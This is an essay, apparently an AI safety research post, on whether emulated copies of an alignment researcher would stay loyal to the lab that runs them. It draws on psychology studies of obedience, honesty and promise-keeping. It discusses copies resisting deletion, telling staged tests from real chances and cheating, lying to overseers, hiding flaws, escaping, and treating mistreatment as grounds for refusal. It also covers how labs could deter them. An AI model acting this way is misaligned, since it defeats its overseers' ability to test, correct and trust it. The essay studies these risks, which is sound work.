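In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, Wei Dai asked about people whose values are more indexical than his. Indexical values refer to the person who holds them, so someone with such values wants to be powerful or clever herself and would get little satisfaction from a copy being so. Wyeth had already conceded some of this. He wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, not just have somebody solve them. For the copying to work, he wrote, such values have to "re-center" on the emulation, and this can fail for highly indexical ones.

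If they do re-center, faithful copying can itself create a conflict. Suppose the researcher wants to survive. Her copy has the same desire, expressed in the same words, but the copy's "I" refers to the copy. If the laboratory has room to keep only one of the thousand copies, each wants to be the one it keeps, and they compete because they have the same policy and character. In twenty years of ordinary work, the researcher never had to say whether she wanted herself to survive or merely someone like her, because nothing she did depended on the answer.

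Non-indexical values cause no such rivalry. If she wants the new AI system to be safe, all thousand copies want the same thing. Wyeth's example is an extremely selfless altruist, who might be roughly aligned with many other altruists even though none of them is a copy of another. Dai mentioned similar people, who would be content for an outside AI to produce a good future for everyone. A copy of such a person would have little selfish reason to resist deletion. But it would be loyal to a good outcome, which does not guarantee an honest report on Friday.

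Wyeth does not find self-referring values odd, because an agent with limited knowledge needs a concept of itself to reason about its own mistakes, and he expects its values to be built partly from such concepts. Dai raised a possibility that would be worse for the laboratory, which is that selfish values might be what people converge on after careful reflection, or even what they ought to have. If so, giving a copy plenty of time to think could make it less loyal.

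### What deletion takes from a copy

How badly a copy wants to avoid deletion depends on what it believes it would lose. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity is not what matters in survival. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) quotes him as saying that what matters is "Relation R", meaning psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness means direct psychological links between a person at different times, such as a memory of an earlier day. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a woman of eighty can be continuous with the child she once was even if she no longer remembers her childhood.

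Suppose the laboratory erases a copy on Friday and starts a new one from the same file on Monday. The new copy will have all of the researcher's memories up to the scan and will lack only what the erased copy experienced during its week. According to Shulman, people who emphasize psychological similarity might consider the erasure no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of carousing, a comparison he credits to a 1994 article by the economist Robin Hanson.

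The comparison is more convincing for an evening than for a year. After a year the copy would have learned new skills and perhaps made friends, all of which the Monday copy would lack. Even a week can matter if the Friday copy has found a dangerous flaw and nobody will read its report. Deletion would then destroy the finding, so even a copy with no interest in its own survival would have a reason to resist.

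Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes a society of emulations, or ems, whose workforce includes copies that exist only for short tasks. Most ems in the book fear that thieves will steal their minds, because theft could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. So a copy may be calm about deletion but still frightened of what someone could do with its file. That fear would give it a motive to destroy the file or prevent the laboratory from passing it on, which the laboratory would regard as a serious breach.

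Shulman uses the word superorganism for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. A company could save an emulation in its most alert state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and erase it when the task was done. He estimates that this could multiply productivity several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. Members of a superorganism would accept this, but emulations that cared about their own survival would rather escape.

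Shulman gives several reasons why a copy might agree to be deleted. It might have a broad view of survival, like Parfit's. It might think that deletion was death and accept it anyway, as a soldier may be willing to die for her country. She might even be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Or the copy might want the computing time to go to whichever copy would do more good. Even a person who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make her copies care about each other. If A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C look after one another.

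Such copies would lack the most obvious selfish motive for a breach. Shulman adds that deleting them after a short time would prevent their values from drifting, and that tests on copies from the same file could reveal those values in advance. But the threat of deletion cannot deter a copy that does not mind it. A superorganism is also loyal to its own aims, so the laboratory can take reassurance from its members' willingness to die for the project only while they agree with the laboratory about what the project is. Shulman notes that a superorganism could staff an ideologically uniform army and police force, which might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

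There is little evidence about how many people hold these views, and less about how they would act on them. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer took the view that the person dies. As he points out, the question concerns someone who continues as the new body, not someone who, like the Friday copy, ends while a copy with the same past goes on. The philosophers were also only filling in a questionnaire, and some might feel differently if they were about to be deleted.

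### A copy that works out where it is

Vladimir Slepnev, a regular participant in online AI safety discussions, pointed out that a person living in Dai's sheltered virtual environment might conclude that they were most likely in a simulation and behave differently as a result. Dai noticed that if the AI outside will act on whatever the simulated person concludes, that person could favor themselves over the biological one whose values they are supposed to represent. For instance, they might ask the AI to spend its resources on keeping their village running. They might also refuse an unpleasant experience that would have improved their judgment, because they would be the one to suffer it.

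Paul Christiano accepted that simulating a person could unavoidably change them in both of these ways. In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, he considers the related case of an AI that does each task by predicting what its user would do and doing it. The user never has to wonder whether she is in a simulation, but the AI might, and if it decides that it probably is, it may do something she would not. Christiano thinks this probably doesn't rule out the approach. He expects the problem to show up in weak systems long before it could cause a catastrophe, and he suggests building imitations that know simulated copies of them may exist but still do what the human would do. That remedy suits an imitation, but an emulation would respond as the researcher would if she discovered that she was a program, and changing that response would mean editing her.

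A copy in the laboratory knows from the start that it is a program, but it does not know which chances to cheat are real. Suppose the laboratory stages fifty tests for every real opportunity, and the copy cannot tell them apart. It should then put the odds that any given chance is a test at 50 to 1. If the copy would gain g by cheating when the opportunity is real and lose l by cheating in a test, cheating has no expected benefit as long as 50l is at least g, which means the penalty need only be one fiftieth as large as the gain.

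But the laboratory was going to erase the Friday copy anyway, so the copy may lose nothing by failing a test. The penalty has to fall on someone the copy cares about, so the loss l depends on the weight w. If w is zero, l is zero too, and no number of tests will deter the copy. The laboratory could instead offer an honest copy something it wants, such as another month or a place in the archive, but this would work only if the copy believed the offer.

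Tests can also make a copy careless. A copy that is almost sure it is in a simulation may cheat out of boredom or in protest because it believes nobody will get hurt. If it is wrong, its cheating could harm real people. The researcher never had that excuse, because in ordinary life she had no good reason to doubt that her actions affected others.

### Refusal by a mistreated copy

A copy might also betray the laboratory because it believes, perhaps rightly, that the laboratory has wronged it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company stages temptations, deceives her into thinking she has escaped, erases her memory when she makes the wrong choice, and deletes many versions of her. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company plausibly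 wrongs her, including destruction, deception, surveillance, confinement and exploitation, since she works without pay or free consent.

Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against developers creating such minds and then aligning them. They do not argue that Emma may lie to the company or sabotage its work. But if the treatment wrongs her, this raises the question of what she owes the people responsible. Most people think that a promise does not bind someone who made it under duress or because they were lied to.

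The researcher's copy is in a better position than Emma in one respect. Emma begins as an incoherent average of many brains, and the company shapes her values until she approves of her situation, so her approval counts for little. The researcher had her values before the scan and volunteered, and her copy remembers signing the agreement.

Whether that signature binds the copy depends on the same views of survival that determine what deletion means to it. If the copy regards itself as a continuation of the researcher, it gave its consent and will lose a week when it is deleted. If it regards itself as a new person, nobody asked it, and the laboratory will kill it on Friday. The laboratory would therefore have its weakest claim on the copies with the most to lose.

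Even if the researcher's consent carries over to the copies, it may not be enough. Bradley and Saad point out that people normally demand stronger evidence of informed consent for a procedure that mainly benefits others, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, than for routine treatment. They add that agreement at one time does not guarantee agreement later. The researcher could not have known what it would be like to wake up as one of a thousand copies. If the laboratory has to deceive the copies to test them, they cannot give fully informed consent.

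If the copy has a legitimate grievance, what it may justifiably do depends on whom its actions could harm. It could stop work and say why, or ask the laboratory to let it tell an outside regulator how the copies are treated. Many people would consider either response compatible with trustworthiness, and some would admire it. Hiding a flaw in the AI system would be harder to justify, because the people the system might harm have done the copy no wrong. Escape is an intermediate case. An unjustly imprisoned person may have a right to run, but an escaped copy could multiply, and people outside would have no way to check its intentions.

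A company might reply that harsh treatment is the lesser evil, because untested emulations could endanger everyone or because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad are skeptical. People have often excused atrocities against outsiders this way, and if every company reasons like this about its rivals, they help create the race they fear. The argument is stronger when the copy makes it. An alignment researcher who thinks AI is very dangerous might accept confinement, tests and deletion for herself, much as a doctor may accept the risk of infection in an epidemic. The laboratory would need to know that she had accepted this treatment and that her copy still did.

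None of this requires settling whether emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to assign a probability of at least 50 percent to Emma being conscious and having moral interests, and they argue that even a 1 percent probability would mean her treatment needed justifying. But a copy's own belief matters more for predicting what it will do, and a faithful copy of a person would almost certainly believe that it was conscious and that others could wrong it.

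The laboratory could remove some of these grievances by archiving its copies instead of deleting them, paying them, or appointing someone to represent their interests. Bradley and Saad consider versions of all three for Emma and find each one insufficient. Saved copies still need someone to look after them indefinitely, paid copies are still captive, and a representative inside the company has no influence over the laws outside it. But these measures could still make copies less tempted to rebel, even if they fall short of justice. If the Friday copy believed it would be archived, it would expect to be paused rather than deleted, and to deal with the laboratory again later.

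Whether the copy believes a promise from the laboratory would depend on the laboratory's incentives. In a repeated game, a player who breaks a promise can expect retaliation. But a laboratory that starts every copy from the same file can break a promise to one copy and delete that copy, and the next one will know nothing about it. For the promise to be credible, somebody other than the laboratory would have to keep a record of it and have the power to tell the next copy what happened to the last one.

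## How well people predict their own conduct

Before scanning the researcher, the laboratory could ask her what she would do as a copy. She has known herself for decades, and asking her takes little effort. Cole Wyeth's expectation that his emulation would be loyal to him is one such answer. The value of these answers depends on how often people correctly predict what they would do when acting decently requires a sacrifice.

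### Forecasts of generosity

The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested how well people predict their own conduct by comparing forecasts with behavior. According to an article in The Psychologist, they asked one group whether they would give to charity, cooperate with another person in an experiment or vote in a coming election, and how likely their peers were to do the same. Then they put a comparable group in the real situation. People consistently said that they were more likely than their peers to do the right thing.

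Epley and Dunning (2000) point out in *Feeling "holier than thou"* that most people cannot be more generous than average, but this alone does not show whether they think too well of themselves or too badly of others. Comparing people's predictions with what they do shows which. In one study, students said they would give about half of a $5 fee to charity. According to ScienceBlog (2001), most people kept their money when real requests came, and their forecasts for others were accurate. Dunning's explanation is that people know how selfish others can be but do not apply that knowledge to themselves because they think they are special.

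The error varies by culture. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports three studies, on sharing out a reward, giving money and avoiding rudeness. People from individualist cultures overestimated their own generosity in all three, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. Later experiments by Nadav Klein and Epley, described in Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, suggest that people think of themselves as less evil than others, rather than holier. That version of the error is more worrying for the laboratory, because it needs to know whether the researcher would hide a flaw, and this is the kind of thing people are readiest to believe they would never do.

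These results suggest asking the researcher what most people would do in the copy's place and assuming that she would do the same. However, people can forecast how others respond to a charity appeal because they have seen many such appeals, but nobody has seen how copies behave. Forecasts about other people can also go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. When Stanley Milgram asked people to predict the results of his 1960s obedience experiments, they expected far fewer participants to obey than actually did.

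### Imagined money and real money

The widest gap between words and conduct comes from a Cambridge experiment reported in *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012). The researchers gave 20 volunteers £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, a volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken or prevent a painful electric shock to a stranger they had just met. At the end, a random multiplier could turn whatever was left into as much as £200. The stranger was in fact working with the experimenters, and the volunteers watched recordings of earlier shocks.

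All 20 volunteers kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. Of these, 7 percent said they would keep any money, and the average amount was £1.53. A separate group of 88 people predicted how others would act, and 74 percent of them wrongly expected people to keep less when the money and the shocks were real.

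Part of the gap may come from how the researchers asked the question. The short description offered a choice between spending the £20 to stop the shocks and keeping it, whereas the real task allowed a small compromise in every round. FeldmanHall and colleagues then gave new groups richer versions of the imaginary task, and the amount people kept rose with each addition. In the richest version, 15 people met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and later shocks were imaginary. They kept almost exactly as much as people who had played for real.

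FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that a bare description leaves people to imagine most of the situation. The rule against hurting others comes to mind easily, but imagined money is not very tempting, so people say they would follow the rule. When they are given the details, they have less to imagine, and their choices move closer to what they would really do.

The groups were small, but the result gives the laboratory a better method than a questionnaire. It could put the researcher in a closed room for a week with a copy's work and schedule, and have her decide on Friday afternoon whether to run the last tests. She would not have to believe that she was a program, since the volunteers in the richest version did not believe the money was real either. But they did know what money and pain were like, and the sample shock reminded them of the pain. The laboratory can reproduce the tedium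 and isolation of a copy's week, but it cannot give her a sample of deletion or let her feel what it is like to control the future of AI development.

### Telling one person from another

A laboratory choosing whom to copy could also use self-predictions to compare candidates. If everyone overestimated their own honesty by the same amount, the laboratory could still pick out the most honest candidate. The predictions would be useless for this purpose if honest and dishonest people made the same ones.

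Suppose that 99 percent of people whose copies would report a flaw predict beforehand that their copies would report it, and that 93 percent of people whose copies would hide it make the same prediction. If the laboratory initially considers a researcher equally likely to be either kind, her assurance raises the probability that her copy would report the flaw from 50 percent to 52 percent. If she admits that her copy might hide it, the probability falls to 12.5 percent. These figures are invented, and in practice an admission might be a good sign, because a candidate who has thought hard about the copy's situation has more reason to be unsure. Rejecting everyone who expressed doubt would also teach the remaining candidates to sound certain.

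Few experiments have compared what people say about moral dilemmas with what the same people do when they face one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had students rate ten imaginary dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. A week or two later, 192 of these students came to a laboratory and saw two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a painful shock from the five mice to the one. The machine gave no shocks, and students were on average 55 percent sure that none would come. Excluding the most skeptical students did not change the results.

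Only 16 percent of them declined to press the button, compared with 34 percent of the 83 students who just read about the mice and said what they would do. The students who faced the real choice had nothing to gain, unlike the volunteers in Cambridge, and they were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five, so the difference does not suggest that people behave worse than they predict. A similar shift could be dangerous in a copy. A researcher might sincerely say that she would never deceive the laboratory, even to prevent a disaster, but her copy might find it easier to do so once the disaster seemed real.

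The students' ratings of the imaginary dilemmas did not significantly predict who would press the button. Plunkett and Greene (2019) challenged this finding by reanalyzing the data using the difference between each student's ratings of acting and of not acting. They found weak evidence that the ratings did predict the choice (p = 0.077) and no evidence that they did not. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) rejected this measure but accepted another criticism, that their sample was too small to show that such ratings predict imaginary choices better than real ones. They asked other laboratories to repeat the experiment.

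*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a larger follow-up, used people instead of mice. Its 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a real, painful shock and giving it to a third person instead. According to the paper's summary, their earlier answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately predict" what they did. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Such answers therefore have some predictive value, but a laboratory would be unwise to choose an original mainly because of them.

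Each participant then faced the same choice again, after watching the consequences of the first. About a third switched, mainly to share the pain out fairly. Bostyn reports that a participant's first choice did not help predict the second, even though only a few minutes had passed. But many of those who switched were following a principle throughout, so an observer who knew that they cared about fairness could have predicted the switch. The laboratory would likewise do better to ask the researcher for her reasons than for a yes or no.

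### Opinions about uploading

Whether the copy behaves as she predicted may also depend on whether it thinks it is her. Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives uploading. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. One question, as worded in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" More philosophers favored death than survival.

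The question covers a single emulation that replaces the original brain. It leaves out cases with many copies or a surviving original. It also doesn't cover how respondents would behave after uploading, and their views on whether they would survive don't settle that. A copy that believed the researcher had died in the scan might still carry out her wishes as faithfully as a good executor, while one that believed it was the researcher might break her promises, as people sometimes break their own.

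A view that someone holds before the scan may also change afterward. A philosopher who had answered "death" would wake up as an emulation remembering a whole life, including giving that answer, and might find it hard to believe that those memories belonged to someone else. No duplicates of people exist yet, so nobody can check this by observing how people treat their own.

### Promises made before the scan

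The laboratory could ask the researcher to promise, rather than predict, that her copies will report every flaw they find. Each copy would wake up remembering that she had made this promise.

There is good evidence that promises affect conduct, even between strangers who will never meet again. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) reports an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. In each of eight rounds, a computer paired students who had not met before, let them exchange short messages, and then picked one of each pair as the decider. The decider could take 14 euros and leave the partner nothing, or take 10 euros and give the partner a five in six chance of 12 euros. Most students had promised to share if picked. Partners never learned what the decider had chosen, and a partner who got nothing might have been unlucky.

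Vanberg tested whether people keep such promises because they dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them or because they want to keep their word for its own sake. To separate the two motives, he had the computer give half of the deciders a new partner after the messages. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The partners did not know, so the switch did not change what they expected.

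| Share of decisions in which the decider shared | Same partner | New partner with a promise from someone else | New partner with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider had promised to share | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Decider had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders who had promised to share did so 73 percent of the time with the person they had promised, the only figure in the table that stands out. With a new partner they shared about half the time, and knowing that the partner was counting on someone else's promise made no significant difference.

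This is encouraging about the copy that expects deletion on Friday, because a promise raised the rate of sharing by about 20 percentage points even though the deciders would not deal with their partners again and had no reputation to protect. However, they broke more than a quarter of their promises for a gain of four euros, and they shared less often in the later rounds. A copy with leverage would face far larger temptations.

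Vanberg's results also suggest that a copy's conduct may depend heavily on whether it regards the researcher's promise as its own. Other people's reliance on a promise does not seem to be enough to make someone feel bound by it. If the copy thinks of the researcher as a different person, her promise may affect it no more than a stranger's promise affected the students, even though the laboratory would be counting on it just the same.

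There are reasons to expect the copy to see the promise as its own. The students had only read the other person's promise on a screen, while the copy would remember making this one, what the woman meant by it and why she thought it right. Her reasons would still seem good to it, at least at first. But when keeping the promise became difficult, the copy could conclude that the woman who made it was somebody else, an excuse no biological person has ever had. Many professional philosophers would agree with that conclusion. The copy could also reach it sincerely, because people who want to be free of an obligation seldom examine the arguments for dropping it closely.

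It also matters whom she promised. If the laboratory starts another copy from the same file ten years later, the staff may have changed, and the new people, like Vanberg's switched partners, will not be the ones she gave her word to.

A one-sided promise may not work at all. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020) argue in *Promises and Partner-Switch* that Vanberg tested informal agreements rather than promises. Most of his students had promised each other the same thing before they knew which of them would have to deliver. A researcher who gives the laboratory her word and gets nothing for her copies in return has no such agreement. To get the benefit of one, the laboratory would probably have to promise the copies something, such as a place in the archive, and keep that promise.

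The simplest remedy is to ask each copy for its own promise after it wakes up. The promise would then be the copy's own, whether or not it is the same person as the researcher. The copy would make it to the people it was about to work with, and would know far more about its situation than the researcher did when she signed. But the copy must be free to refuse, because if it expects the laboratory to delete it for refusing, it will agree regardless of what it intends to do.

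## Experiments on how situations change moral behavior

To keep the researcher's promise, the copy must do in one situation what she undertook to do in another. For about a century, psychologists have measured how much people's conduct varies between situations. Several philosophers have concluded from the results that features of the situation explain moral behavior better than stable character traits do, a view called situationism. If they are right, the researcher's record is mainly evidence about the places where she worked, and a copy somewhere very different might behave very differently.

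### Honesty in schoolchildren

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody could tell. Some graded their own tests from an answer key, unaware that the psychologists had already copied their answers. Others reported their scores in athletic contests, or were told to keep their eyes shut while doing puzzles that nobody could do well without peeking.

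Hartshorne and May reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that a child's conduct on one test of honesty was a poor guide to how the same child would behave on another. The correlation between two different tests was typically about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60 percent of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40 percent of those who don't. Darley and Batson, in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), took these results to mean that resistance to temptation is not a fixed characteristic of a person.

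The children were much more consistent when they faced the same temptation again. Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett point out in *The Person and the Situation* (1991) that copying from an answer key on one test correlated at nearly 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test months later. A child's record was therefore good evidence of how the child would act in similar situations, but weak evidence of how the child would act in different ones. Roger Burton reanalyzed the data in 1963 and found a somewhat stronger general tendency to be honest than Hartshorne and May had, though it was still modest. Children's habits may also be less settled than those of a researcher with a twenty-year career.

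### Obedience to an experimenter

Stanley Milgram's experiments, which he began at Yale in 1961, put adults under far more pressure. A volunteer, the "teacher", tested a "learner" on word pairs and punished each mistake with an electric shock, using 30 switches labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave him up to four increasingly firm prompts to continue, and stopped the session if he still refused. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts.

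Milgram then changed the setting, using new volunteers each time. His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) gives these figures, among others:

| Version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another volunteer (an actor) works the switches while the participant does a minor task | 92.5% |
| Learner next door, protesting audibly | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant must hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
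| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | 20.5% |
| Two fellow teachers (actors) refuse to go on | 10% |

Differences between the volunteers don't explain these results, since Milgram recruited them in much the same way throughout. Two of the rows are directly relevant to a copy. People find it much easier to refuse when the colleagues around them refuse, but a copy that works only with other copies of the same woman will seldom see anyone refuse unless it was already close to refusing. The most obedient volunteers were far from the learner, and a copy that writes reports about an AI system is also far from the people the system might hurt.

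In the telephone version of Milgram's experiment, several volunteers gave weaker shocks than the experimenter ordered and assured him that they were following instructions. Most people would say they behaved well, but they lied to the person in charge because they thought his project was hurting somebody. A laboratory that emulated one of them could expect the emulation to disobey and lie too if the laboratory's own project looked harmful.

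Ethical rules now prevent anyone from repeating the full procedure in the United States. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In the comparable version of Milgram's experiment, 33 of 40 volunteers (82.5 percent) continued past that point, and 26 of them went to the end. In Burger's, 28 of 40 (70 percent) were ready to continue, a difference small enough to be chance. When Burger added an actor who refused, 63 percent were still ready to continue, so one dissenter had much less effect than Milgram's two. In Poland, Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues found that 72 of 80 people went to the end of a version with ten switches. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* notes that this obedience rate is higher than Milgram's, but at lower levels of shock.

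The willingness to go to 150 volts replicates well, while the finding that 65 percent went to 450 rests on Milgram's own sessions. Some of his volunteers also suspected a trick. Using material from Milgram's archive, Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that volunteers convinced the learner was suffering tended to stop earlier than those who had doubts. This makes the volunteers look better, but it also supports the worry that an emulation that suspects it is being tested will be careless.

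### The people who refused

A laboratory choosing whom to emulate would like someone who would have stopped giving shocks in Milgram's obedience experiments. Dominic Packer's 2008 analysis of eight versions of the experiment found that refusals clustered at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be released. His cries grew worse after that but made little further difference, so the people who refused seem to have been responding to his demand rather than to the amount of pain.

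Milgram and his student Alan Elms looked for personality differences between 20 people who had obeyed the experimenter and 20 who had defied him. Those who obeyed scored higher on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, while a standard clinical inventory separated the groups poorly. But the volunteers filled in these questionnaires after the experiment, and obeying might have affected their answers about authority. Milgram wrote in his book that he was certain obedience had a complex personality basis, but that he and his colleagues had not found it.

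Burger measured his volunteers' empathy and desire to control events beforehand. Those who stopped scored no higher on empathy than those who went on. A desire to control events was more common among those who stopped in the basic version, but not when an actor had refused first. So few people stopped that Burger could easily have missed a moderate difference, and one positive result among several comparisons could be luck.

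A French experiment gives a laboratory more reason to worry about whom it chooses to emulate. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) interviewed people eight months after they had taken part in a version of Milgram's procedure that producers had disguised as a television game show. Participants who described themselves as more conscientious and agreeable had given stronger shocks. These qualities help people get good references and advance in their careers. The sample was small and participants again answered the questionnaires after the experiment, but a person may be reliable partly because she finds it hard to defy the people who rely on her.

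### Seminary students in a hurry

Darley and Batson based their experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and another religious official pass an injured man on the road and an outsider stops to help. Over three days in December 1970, they sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to record a short talk in the building next door. Some were to speak about the parable and the rest about jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

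An assistant had told some students that they were late, some that the people next door were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. Of those told they had time to spare, 63 percent offered some kind of help, compared with 45 percent of those told that people were ready for them and 10 percent of those told they were late. The subject of the talk made no statistically significant difference, and neither did the students' scores on three measures of what religion meant to them.

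Hurry had the largest effect in the study, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were small. These percentages correspond to 5 of 8 students, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10, so if two more of the late students had stopped, their rate would have been 30 percent. A forum post, *Good Samaritans in experiments*, criticizes the claim that preparing to talk about the parable did not increase helping. Of the students with that topic, 10 of 19 helped, compared with 6 of the other 21. That is nearly twice the rate, but the study was too small to tell whether the difference was real. The post also objects to a result about which students gave excessive help, because Darley and Batson ran many tests on the 16 who helped at all, and some were likely to be statistically significant by chance.

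It is also unclear whether the late students behaved worse. According to Darley and Batson, almost all of them recalled afterward that the man might have needed help, but several had not realized this as they passed. Others arrived looking anxious and seem to have been torn between stopping for the man and meeting the experimenter who was waiting for them. In a 1978 follow-up with other students, Batson and colleagues found that hurry reduced helping mainly when people believed the experimenter was counting on them. The late students were keeping an appointment, which is a form of reliability. Emulations working to a deadline may fail in the same way, by concentrating so hard on the task they accepted that they do not notice a problem outside it.

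The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, adds little evidence about how situations change moral behavior. Thibault Le Texier examined its archives and interviewed participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the organizers had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners and let them know what results they hoped for, so the guards' behavior does not show the effect of the situation alone.

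### Cooperation in the final round

None of these volunteers faced a situation like the copy's Friday afternoon. Players in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments come closer, because they know exactly when their dealings will end. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports a reanalysis of data from five earlier experiments and a new experiment with 212 students in New York. Each student played a game of four or eight rounds with an anonymous partner, then started again with a new partner, up to 30 times. The game had an easy version and a hard version. In the easy version, a player gained less by defecting against a cooperator and lost less by cooperating with a defector.

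| Version | Cooperation in the first round: first game, thirtieth game | Cooperation in the last round: first game, thirtieth game |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 48%, 15% | 14%, 0% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 44%, 58% | 22%, 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 45%, 45% | 18%, 0% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 57%, 88% | 26%, 9% |

In the easy eight-round version, nearly all experienced players began by cooperating, and nearly all finished by defecting. Most had settled on a threshold strategy, cooperating with a cooperative partner up to a chosen round and defecting from then on. As players learned that others did this, they moved their own threshold earlier to defect before their partners did. Theory predicts this unraveling, but it was slow. Even after thirty games, first-round cooperation in this version showed no sign of it.

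These figures do not directly measure how often people betray trust. Some last-round defections were replies to a partner who had defected earlier. The players had also made no promises to each other, and someone who defects against a stranger she expects to defect has not broken a trust. Still, Embrey and colleagues cite two other experiments, designed to separate motives for cooperating, which found that players cooperated mainly because doing so earned them more while the game continued.

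A laboratory that restarts its copies from a saved file has one advantage over these experimenters. The students learned from the end of one game how to behave at the end of the next, whereas each new copy is facing its first ending. Cooperation in the last round was low even in the first game, but always higher than it later became. Conversation among the copies could reduce this advantage. In an experiment by Kagel and McGee that Embrey and colleagues describe, teams of two who discussed their moves defected earlier than individuals did.

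The most encouraging evidence in their survey comes from a much longer online experiment, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. As in New York, players began defecting earlier in the games, but this shift mostly stopped by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected first, although this cost them a significant amount of money. The average obscured the difference between two kinds of players, one of which hardly responded to the approaching end of a game.

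### Lies that nobody can trace

In a common experiment on dishonesty, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can prove that a particular person lied, but if far more than a sixth of the group report the best number, some of them did. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Some lied, but most were far more honest than someone who cared only about money would have been. Several other studies have found that people who cheat in such experiments are more likely to cheat outside them.

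Gerlach and colleagues' meta-analysis *The truth about lies* (2019) covers 565 experiments, including coin tosses, number puzzles that people score themselves, and games in which one player can deceive another. Dishonesty depended on features of the situation, such as the size of the reward and whether the lie affected someone else, and on personal characteristics such as age and gender. People were more dishonest in laboratories than in field studies. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs that journals had favored some results over others, so the exact rates may be unreliable.

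A questionnaire can identify some of the people who are less likely to lie. Earlier studies had found that people who scored higher on Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, cheated less. To measure that link more precisely, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalyzed 16 studies in which people had one chance to cheat for money. The studies had 5,002 participants in total, far more than any of the work on obedience. Unlike the search for Milgram's refusers, this work has found a trait that helps predict a single dishonest act. But the participants had no reason to fake their answers, whereas a candidate for copying might, and the temptation to steal a few dollars is easier to resist than the temptation to change the course of AI development.

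The copies would also lack the privacy of a die roll, because if a thousand copies of one woman reported too many sixes, all of them would come under suspicion.

### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend the values of their culture more strongly. In an experiment that Jeff Greenberg and colleagues published in 1994, American students wrote about their own death or another subject, then read one essay praising the United States and one criticizing it. Those who had written about death preferred the favorable essay's author by a wider margin.

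If the effect were real and applied to copies, a copy facing deletion might become more loyal to its own side, which could be the laboratory or the other copies. But *Many Labs 4* tried to reproduce the effect at 17 sites, with 1,550 participants after exclusions, and found none, whether or not the original psychologists had advised the site. Armand Chatard and colleagues objected that several sites had recruited fewer people than planned, and that the effect appeared at the remaining advised sites when they excluded those. Excluding sites after seeing the results leaves less data and makes a chance finding more likely, so the objection does not re-establish the original result.

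The failure removes one reason to expect a particular change in a copy, but it does not show that a copy would stay calm. The students spent a few minutes writing about their own deaths, which most of them could expect to be decades away, and then rated two essays. An experimenter could not ethically tell them that they would die at six o'clock and leave them in charge of something important.

### Whether people have characters

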